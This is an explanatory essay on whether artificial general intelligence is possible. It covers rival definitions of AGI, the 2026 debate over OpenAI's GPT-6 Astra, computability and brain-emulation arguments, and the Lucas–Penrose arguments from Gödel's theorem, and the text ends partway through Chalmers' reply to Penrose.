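# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible, and What the Doubts Mean for Smaller AI Goals

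## What is being asked when people ask whether AGI is possible?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with roughly the breadth and level of human intelligence. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Narrow AI has existed for decades, so nobody doubts that it is possible. Philosophers and mathematicians were arguing over whether a machine could ever have general intelligence long before there was an AI industry.

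The term "AGI" is newer than the argument over whether machines with general intelligence are possible. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser traces the term to a small group of researchers who kept working on thinking machines through the lean years of the 1990s. One of them recalled that "people thought you were a nutcase" for mentioning the subject. The term has since spread to company charters and stock-market reporting, and its meaning has shifted.

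### Definitions that disagree

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). This definition leaves out anything people do without pay. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If she is right, whether a system counts as AGI could change without any change to the system itself.

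Other definitions are based on human mental abilities. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, quotes a widely cited one that requires AGI to match or surpass the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." Psychologists have long used batteries of tests that isolate single abilities, such as retrieving memories or processing what one sees. The definition's proposers give similar tests to AI systems and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100 percent, so a system could meet the definition without ever earning money.

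ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." By this definition, a system gets credit for how little experience it needs to learn something new, not for what it already knows.

On a podcast in March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took AGI to mean the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, Roytburg reports. According to Fox Business, Huang and Nvidia have also defined it as passing professional exams across a range of fields with top-tier scores.

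A system can easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. It might do very well on the bar exam and the medical boards, and so count as AGI on Nvidia's exam definition, but fail OpenAI's because it couldn't handle a single case or patient through a working week. The large language models of 2023, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, are a real example. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that year that such models already were AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Hardly anyone thought those models were better than people at most paid work. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate scales, on which a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the first language models were general but barely articulate.

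Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. This is a serious objection under ARC Prize's definition, which centers on efficiency, but it is irrelevant under OpenAI's, which concerns how well a system does a job, regardless of how much data it needed. Older proposals also include physical and social abilities. In the coffee test, for example, described in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, a robot must make coffee in a stranger's house. Some theorists hold that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence.

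### The quarrel of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer software by itself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thinks it came in bits and pieces (Fortune, 2026). Three days later Huang, whose company made the chips that trained the model, posted that "AGI has arrived." By Roytburg's count, it was Huang's third such announcement.

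Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions," as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. On the day of the release, Marcus (2026) had called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but denied that its test scores proved AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

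Both sides were looking at much the same results. ARC Prize had tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, where players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Astra needed fewer actions on 96 percent of the levels than the median person who had completed them. This is strong evidence of progress for anyone who defines AGI by efficient learning. But ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI," and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

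Scores were lower on tests closer to office work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's own figures, including 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI also launched Astra without results on one of its own benchmarks of economic work, an omission that bears directly on the charter's definition. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for scoring and comparing AI systems.) Someone who thinks of AGI as quick learning could therefore conclude from September's evidence that it had nearly been achieved, while someone who thinks of it as the ability to do paid work could conclude that it had not been shown, and neither would have a fact wrong.

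The AGI Society, a research association, reviewed the two executives' statements and found that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang's later explanation made matters worse. Long Yue (2026), writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn, reports that Huang agreed at a conference that month that the AGI moment had come. His example was the self-driving car, which he called superintelligent at driving and said did not also need to be able to cook an omelette. But a car that can only drive is narrow AI. Brockman told reporters that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

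The doubters' standard has shifted too. Marcus helped develop a definition of AGI, as Forrester notes, but replied to Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet at the end of 2024. Success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Forrester reasonably objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

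But part of the dispute is about facts. Marcus's main question about Astra was whether its abilities hold up outside the tests. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already accused people who made earlier claims of AGI of confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. More testing can answer Marcus's question, but it cannot settle whether a system deserves the name AGI if it learns games faster than people do and fails at more than half of a set of automation tasks.

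### Goals that somebody could settle

One alternative is to argue about an incremental target, which is a stated task or level of ability short of AGI, with a test for whether anyone has reached it. A complete target includes the task, the threshold for success, the conditions of the attempt, a date and a judge.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set such a target for driverless vehicles in 2005. A vehicle had to drive about 132 miles of desert track within ten hours, with nobody aboard and no human help during the run. Teams received the route only two hours before the start. DARPA judged the event on 8 October, and Stanford University's car finished in just under seven hours, which left no doubt that it had met the target.

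The conditions are the easiest part to neglect. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next, and Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7 percent. In a second set-up, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9 percent. OpenAI used the higher number in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A prediction of "90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the autumn" would have been right in the second set-up and wrong in the first.

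Huang's test of building a billion-dollar company has the same weakness. It sounds measurable because companies have valuations, but whether an AI passes depends on how much humans may help. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the idea stays hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, builds such a business.

Dates also matter, because a prediction with a deadline can be shown to be wrong when the deadline passes. ARC Prize sets no date for ARC-AGI-3, which is reasonable for a measuring instrument but leaves no deadline to miss. The bet between Marcus and Brundage runs to the end of 2027, so one of them will have been wrong by then, although the term "Oscar-calibre" leaves much to the judges' discretion.

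### Some terms from computing

Arguments about what machines can and cannot do rely on a few technical ideas. An algorithm is a finite list of steps that a person or machine can follow without using judgement. For example, one algorithm finds the largest number that divides both 48 and 18. The first step is to divide 48 by 18, which leaves a remainder of 12. Dividing 18 by 12 then leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. The same procedure works for any two positive whole numbers.

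A problem is computable if some algorithm gives the right answer in every case, and some problems are not computable. In 1936 Alan Turing proved a result that, in modern terms, means no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of the prediction, looping for ever if the checker predicts a stop and stopping if it predicts a loop. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can be right about every program.

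A problem can be computable but impractical to solve. For example, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁵ orders in which to visit 25 towns, so a computer that checked a billion orders a second would need nearly 500 million years to find the shortest route by checking them all. Better methods handle 25 towns easily, but no known method keeps the work manageable in every case as the number of towns grows. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it is solvable in principle but the resources needed to solve it become impractically large as the problem grows.

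Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A learning program given the pairs 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6 will probably settle on doubling and predict 8 for the input 4. But the rule "double x, then add (x−1)(x−2)(x−3)" fits all three pairs just as well and gives 14. A program that settles on doubling does so because of a built-in preference for some patterns over others, in this case simple ones. Such a preference is called an inductive bias.

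A learner's examples are drawn from a pattern of probabilities called a distribution. A program that learns to read handwritten digits from American envelopes is trained on few sevens with a bar through the stem, which are common on German envelopes. If the program is then used on German envelopes, the distribution changes, and it may begin to misread sevens even though the program is the same.

### Five claims that sound alike

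"AGI is not going to happen" can mean at least five things.

1. AGI is impossible in principle, because some law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, shows that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind.
2. AGI is possible in principle but infeasible with the time, data, energy and knowledge that people could ever command. Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, allow that thinking may be a form of computation, and argue that producing a human-like mind by learning from data is intractable.
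3. AGI is feasible, but not by present methods. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argues that pure scaling, which means making the same kind of model larger and feeding it more data, has failed to produce AGI.
4. AGI is feasible, but not soon. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, comes close to this position. Halperin told Roytburg to expect something like the dot-com boom over the next five years, only faster and harder: "Not the singularity. Not yet." Part of the reasoning concerns bonds. Each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to interest rates after inflation, and those rates are nowhere near what an explosion of growth would bring.
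5. The term is too vague for any of this to be true or false. Johnson declines to credit Astra with AGI on the ground that there is no stable definition to judge it by. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has himself called the term "very poorly defined," as Information Age reports.

Apart from the charge of vagueness, the claims run from boldest to most modest, and each concedes what the one before it denies. Evidence for a modest claim therefore doesn't support a bolder one. Marcus could be right about scaling in every detail without this supporting Lucas's claim, and a mistake in Lucas's argument would be no reason to expect AGI by 2030. A single working AGI would refute Lucas's claim, but it would not refute Marcus's if its builders had used some new method. The phrase "present methods" is also a problem, because the methods keep changing. Marcus has campaigned for years for systems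 that build explicit symbolic models of their surroundings, and he saw Astra's tendency to do so in ARC Prize's games as a vindication.

The objection that "AGI" is vague weakens some of these claims more than others. A vague term can still have clear cases. A pocket calculator is plainly not AGI, and a machine that could learn and do everything that any human can plainly would be. Lucas and his opponents disagree about whether that second machine is possible, so their dispute makes sense even if the term is fairly loose. Vagueness is a bigger problem for a forecast that AGI will arrive in a particular year, because the first system that anyone calls AGI will almost certainly be a borderline case, as Astra was.

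People who believe in AGI also need to argue for their view. *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, 2012) examined the expectation that machines will reach human intelligence and then quickly surpass it. The paper found neither a sound argument for this from premises that a neutral person would accept nor a body of observed evidence. It concluded that the belief was an act of faith, comparable to belief in miracles, though it might still turn out to be true. The charge of missing evidence has lost much of its force since 2012, because people who expect AGI soon can now point to a long run of measured gains. The argument has moved to whether those gains support the forecast. The demand for premises that a neutral person would accept applies just as much to the simpler claim that AGI is possible at all.

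## What is the case that AGI is possible in principle?

Most people who think AGI is possible in principle rely on an argument from the human brain. Human beings have general intelligence, and they owe it to a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms. If a machine could do what that object does, the machine would have general intelligence too. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The human brain produces human intelligence.
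2. The brain is a physical system, and its parts obey physical laws.
3. A computer can simulate any physical system as closely as anyone likes.
4. A machine that simulated a brain closely enough would act as intelligently as a person.
5. Therefore a machine with human-level general intelligence is possible.

The argument is valid, so an opponent has to deny at least one premise. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defends a more ambitious version, which says that people will be able to emulate a brain "before long", meaning within centuries. That prediction about what people can achieve needs more support than the claim that no law of nature rules it out.

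### Who disputes which premise

Dualists in the tradition of Descartes hold that part of the mind is non-physical and affects what the brain does. If nobody could simulate or artificially create that influence, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for this strong form of it, but doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

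Simulation has more opponents. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose both argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought, and Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem would rule it out too. Chalmers replies that an artificial intelligence need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he accepts that they are physical, so an engineer could in principle build a device that used them too. This reply preserves the possibility of AGI only by dropping the claim that a digital computer would be enough, and today's AI systems run on digital computers.

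John Searle and Ned Block accept that a machine might behave exactly as a person does, but deny that this would mean it has a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. The definitions of AGI that OpenAI and ARC Prize use also concern what a system can do, so AGI in those senses could be possible even if Searle and Block are right.

### From Turing's clerks to Deutsch's principle

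People often defend the premise about simulation by citing the Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in the 1930s. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method, which is logicians' term for an algorithm that a person could carry out with pencil and paper. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. An ordinary computer is roughly a Turing machine with limited memory.

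The Church–Turing thesis is almost universally accepted, but it doesn't support the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that in 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums by rote, and that Turing was describing what such a person could do. The thesis doesn't settle whether that person's brain, or a thunderstorm, does something that no Turing machine could reproduce. The encyclopedia warns that some claims now called the Church–Turing thesis are "at best very distant relatives" of the original.

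The physicist David Deutsch proposed a relative of the Church–Turing thesis in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). Now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, it holds that any physical object on which an experiment is possible can be "perfectly simulated by a universal model computing machine operating by finite means." Deutsch calls a simulation perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the machine from the object. "Finite means" requires that only a finite part of the machine changes at each step, that the change depends only on a finite part, and that the rule for the change can be written down in full.

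A Turing machine can't meet this standard in Newtonian physics. Quantities such as position vary continuously there, so an object has more possible states than a machine has possible finite inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose memory elements can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle if the machine is this quantum computer. It can do some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it can't calculate any additional functions of whole numbers.

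Deutsch did not prove that nature obeys the principle. He compared it to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it could. He suggested that such a theory might arise if physicists discovered a device that could determine, within a fixed time, whether any given program would eventually stop. No algorithm can do that, but logic doesn't forbid a physical object from doing it. Deutsch thought the evidence favoured the principle. Black-hole physics, for example, suggests that any region with a finite surface has only a finite number of distinguishable states. But he wrote that the question "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better.

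In a later essay, which the Oxford Martin School has posted, Deutsch went further and wrote that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal, even though he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years. The 1985 paper supports the weaker conclusion that AGI is possible if the principle is true, and in 2026 the principle was still a conjecture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, assumes that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. It describes this assumption as widely accepted but not undisputed, and names Penrose as a dissenter.

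The argument from the brain could survive some failures of the principle, because it only requires a computer to simulate the brain well enough to reproduce intelligent behaviour. For example, an effect inside black holes that no computer could simulate perfectly would refute Deutsch's principle, but it wouldn't support Penrose's argument. Penrose's argument requires an effect in the brain that no computer can even approximate and that affects what people can do.

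### What a neural network can represent

Another argument starts from the mathematics of neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI. A network of the simplest kind multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up, passes each sum through a fixed curve and then adds up the results, again with weights. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that such networks are universal approximators. In symbols, the network computes

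g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b),

where x is the list of inputs, σ is the fixed curve, and A, b and C hold the adjustable numbers. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, however small. As long as σ is not a polynomial, some network of this form stays within that margin of f over the whole range.

For example, let the curve be r(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the target be x² for x between 0 and 1. The two-unit network 0.5·r(x) + r(x − 0.5) produces two straight line segments that meet the target at 0, 0.5 and 1, with an error of at most 0.0625. Ten units, with ten shorter segments, can reduce the largest error to 0.0025, and more units can bring it as close to zero as desired.

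If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person has seen and heard to what the person does next, then by the universal approximation theorem some network should be able to approximate it. But Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, point out that the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. Training usually adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error on examples, and it can stop at a poor solution. The examples may also fail to identify the right function. A network can represent both doubling and a more complicated rule that agrees with doubling at 1, 2 and 3, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that a network trained on those three examples will learn one rather than the other.

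The guarantee also covers only a bounded range. At x = 3, far outside the range for which it was built, the two-unit network gives 4 instead of 9. Landgrebe and Smith think life is normally like this, since people constantly meet situations unlike earlier ones. They also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function, whereas human behaviour keeps changing. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a single fixed function can describe how a person's reactions change with experience if its inputs include that experience. Such a function would be enormously complicated, and nobody knows how to write it down or how many examples would be enough to learn it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the ability to represent functions "is not the bottleneck."

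### Doing the same job without copying the brain

A machine may not need to simulate a brain. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that what makes something a thought or a memory is the job it does, whatever it is made of. The case for AGI can use a more modest version of this idea, which requires only that a machine match a brain's abilities by any method that works.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to a book by Landgrebe and Smith, defines the distinction in terms of functions. One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the other if it also produces those outputs in the same way, such as by following the same algorithm. For example, two programs might both find the largest number that divides 48 and 18. One uses repeated division, as in the method described earlier. The other tries 18,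 17, 16 and so on until it reaches 6. The second program simulates the first but does not emulate it.

Rapaport, a computer scientist who also works in philosophy, says that most AI researchers want simulation in this sense. There is no generic human brain, and human abilities vary widely, so a machine would only have to perform within the human range, and it could make mistakes, as people do.

This version of the argument doesn't require the brain to be a digital computer. Rapaport cites the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who uses a broader concept of computation than Turing's. The brain is a mechanism that computes in this broader sense, even if it doesn't work like a laptop. Someone can therefore reject the comparison between brains and laptops and still think another mechanism could do a brain's job. Rapaport still considers it an open research question whether ordinary digital computation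 is enough.

Evolution provides some further support. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. But evolution may have needed a great deal of luck, or a history too long and complicated to repeat. Human existence is poor evidence against this, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are. Still, even one lucky success shows that physical processes can produce general intelligence, which is all that possibility in principle requires.

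### Copying a brain

Brain emulation is the most literal way to apply the argument. Researchers would map a brain's neurons and their connections, work out how each part behaves, and simulate the whole on a computer. Chalmers defines emulation as simulating the internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, so the simulation need not be exact.

Neuron counts can be a misleading measure of progress. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 10¹¹ neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors. But Izhikevich generated the connections from general statistics about brain anatomy, so the network was not a copy of anyone's brain and had none of a person's abilities.

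Maps of real brains are much smaller. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Such a diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each one affects the next, so it is not enough to simulate the worm on a computer. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium, an international group of neuroscientists, published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections.

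The fly has also provided the best test so far of how much detail a brain model needs. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model of more than 125,000 neurons from an earlier release of the same map. Every neuron followed the same simple rule of adding up incoming signals, letting the total leak away over time, and firing when it crossed a threshold. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons help to start feeding, and experiments on living flies supported its predictions. The model left out hormones and learning, and it reproduced the behaviour of only a few circuits.

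By 2025, work on mammals had covered more cells but had not produced a working copy of a brain. That April the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections, along with recordings of activity from some 75,000 neurons. In November the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from data about cell types and typical connections, so it modelled mouse cortex in general rather than one mouse's cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues still listed simulating a full human brain among the things that might or might not be possible even for an AI far beyond human level.

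### Equations for 10²⁶ particles

Landgrebe and Smith think that the argument from the brain fails even if the brain is entirely physical, as they believe it is. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system after a time t comes from applying the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

to its starting state. Here ħ is a constant of nature, and H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the system's energies and forces. A computer could use this formula only if somebody supplied both H and the starting state. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Nobody has the equations for all that, and nobody could measure the starting state.

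If AGI required a particle-by-particle copy of a brain, it would be possible in principle but out of reach in practice. Storing just one byte for each particle would fill a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives. An exact quantum description on an ordinary computer would take far more storage, because the amount of information can double with every particle added.

But there are good reasons to doubt that intelligence depends on that much detail. The particles in a brain move constantly and are arranged differently in every person, yet people stay intelligent from one moment to the next and have similar abilities. In a draft of the same paper, Rapaport (2023) borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. A balloonist who knew the position of every atom of gas in the balloon would have far more information than one who knew only the gas's temperature and pressure, but nearly all of it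 would be useless for flying. The fly model adds a little evidence for this view, since it made correct predictions without information about individual molecules.

Landgrebe and Smith's partial answer is that intelligent behaviour depends on how the whole system functions, and they point out that intoxication and psychiatric illness can disrupt it. These cases show that chemistry matters to thought, but not that every particle does. A simulation could include a drug's effects on neurons without tracking each molecule. How much detail is enough for human-level abilities is an empirical question, and results from a few circuits in a fly are far from enough to settle it.

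Their other reply is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open-ended world. But people can't predict an open-ended world either, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence partly as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation. A simulated brain that received the same signals as a real one would respond the same way, so it would also have that ability.

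Their remaining, broader argument is that nobody can obtain adequate models of complex systems such as people. They say explicitly that they don't claim such systems are uncomputable "once known", and that their view is compatible with simulation in principle. Although they call AGI impossible, here they are arguing that it is infeasible.

### What follows from the argument

Landgrebe and Smith have compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would violate the laws of thermodynamics. Physicists can state those laws exactly and have tested them for well over a century, but nobody has identified a comparable law that AGI would violate. Rapaport similarly distinguishes not knowing any method of modelling a complex system from having a proof that no method could exist. Turing proved that no general method can predict whether programs stop, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof that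 AGI is impossible.

Human beings show that no law forbids general intelligence in physical objects, which makes the case for AGI stronger than it would be for a machine unlike anything in nature. An opponent has to find a law that allows general intelligence in brains but forbids it in anything people could build. No such barrier is known, but that doesn't prove AGI is possible. Proof would require either showing that computers can simulate everything that matters in a brain, or building a working AGI.

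Even if that can't be done, engineers learn very little from the argument. It applies equally to a brain copied neuron by neuron, a trained network and a device nobody has thought of, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. It puts no limit on the cost, and it would be just as sound if AGI were a thousand years away. Chalmers accepted the argument in 2010, but wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

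## Do Gödel's theorem or the Chinese room show that machines cannot think?

Two famous arguments challenge the idea that a computer could match a human mind. John Lucas, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that people can recognise mathematical truths that a computer cannot prove. John Searle imagined a man in a room to argue that a computer could answer questions exactly as a person does and still understand nothing, so his argument sets no such limit on what computers can do.

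### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting assumptions, with exact rules for deriving further statements from them. Checking a proof in such a system takes no judgement, so a computer can do it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, this means that the system's language contains statements the system can neither prove nor disprove.

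Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "this formula has a proof" became a claim about whole numbers. He could then build, for any such system F, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G." If F proved G, then F, which can check proofs by arithmetic, would also prove that G has a proof. That is the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

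Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of a mind. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that some machine captures everything a mathematician can prove.
2. The machine has finitely many parts and follows definite rules, so its results are the theorems of some formal system, F.
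3. Somebody builds the Gödel sentence G for F.
4. F cannot prove G, so the machine cannot produce G as a truth.
5. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true.
6. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom does not solve the problem, because it creates a different machine, with a different formal system and a new Gödel sentence. Lucas also considers a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. A finite rule generates these sentences, so the enlarged system still has a Gödel sentence that is not among them. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must commit to one definite machine, and Lucas then finds the sentence that defeats it.

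Lucas denied only that one machine could reproduce every piece of mind-like behaviour. He expected engineers to build machines that could reproduce any particular piece, and even outdo people at it, just as there is a number larger than any given number but no largest number. He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated artefact might come to have a mind of its own, although he would then have stopped calling it a machine. This doesn't help anyone who wants to build AGI on a digital computer, because a computer still runs a program however complicated it becomes.

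### The step that fails

The problem with step 5 is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, as Lucas acknowledged. People have been wrong about whether a system is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege thought he had found a sound foundation for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell discovered a contradiction in it. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so anyone who trusted Frege's system and declared its Gödel sentence true would have been mistaken.

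A machine can also prove the conditional statement "if this system is consistent, then G." Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, explains that the proof of the second theorem works by deriving this statement inside the system itself. The mathematician therefore has no advantage over the machine without some further way of knowing that the machine is consistent.

People can prove that some simple systems are consistent. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, did this for elementary number theory, but his proof used assumptions from outside that theory, and a machine with the same assumptions could carry it out too. The case that Lucas needs is much harder, because F is supposed to contain everything the mathematician can prove. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that such a system might be too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to build its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians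 and computers could help, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. But besides building the sentence, the helpers would have to establish that F is consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not guarantee that they could.

Lucas's main defence is that people can reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it to think at all. But even if they must assume it, the assumption could be false.

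Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas's argument has no force against such a machine, which can prove every statement, including its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that human contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". People withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, he said, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This describes people's behavior fairly, but it doesn't prove that they are consistent. Someone's beliefs could contain a contradiction so deep that nobody has ever drawn a conclusion from it. People might also reason by a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement.

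The philosopher C. H. Whiteley applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so. Machines are therefore not obviously alone in being unable to assert a truth that others can see.

Turing (1950) answered this kind of argument eleven years before Lucas published it. His 1936 theorem implies that every question-answering machine will answer some question wrongly or not at all. He replied that this establishes a limit for each particular machine, but that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof," that the human intellect has no such limit. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted them all, since another machine might be cleverer than that person.

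Lucas had a good reply to Turing's point that another machine might be cleverer. He was asking whether a mind could be the same as some machine, not which was superior, so he only needed to find a flaw in each candidate. But he never supplied the proof that Turing found missing, that human minds are free of the limits Gödel's theorem places on machines.

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas needs a reason to reject the second possibility, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

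Even Gödel's choice concerns an idealised mathematician. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) defines the issue as whether the mathematical output of an idealised human mind matches that of any idealised finite machine. A real person produces only a finite number of theorems before dying, and some program could print exactly those. Lucas answered this objection by arguing that what matters is what a person *could* do. His answer is reasonable in a debate about the nature of mind, but, as Rapaport pointed out, AGI would only have to perform within the human range.

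### Penrose's second attempt

Penrose defended an argument much like Lucas's in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found the new argument much more interesting and remarked that readers had widely ignored it. It tries to do without separate evidence that F is consistent. Call a system sound if it proves only true statements. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, has a mathematician reason roughly as follows:

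1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F contains every method of proof open to human beings.
2. I trust those methods, so F must be sound. If I add the assumption "I am F" to it, the enlarged system, F′, must be sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just deduced that sentence from the assumption "I am F," using my own methods. F′ contains both, so F′ should be able to prove it.
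5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers thinks the weak point is the claim that people know their own reasoning to be sound. He tries to show that this claim alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not people are machines. If he is right, the contradiction in step 5 is no evidence against the supposition that the mathematician is F.

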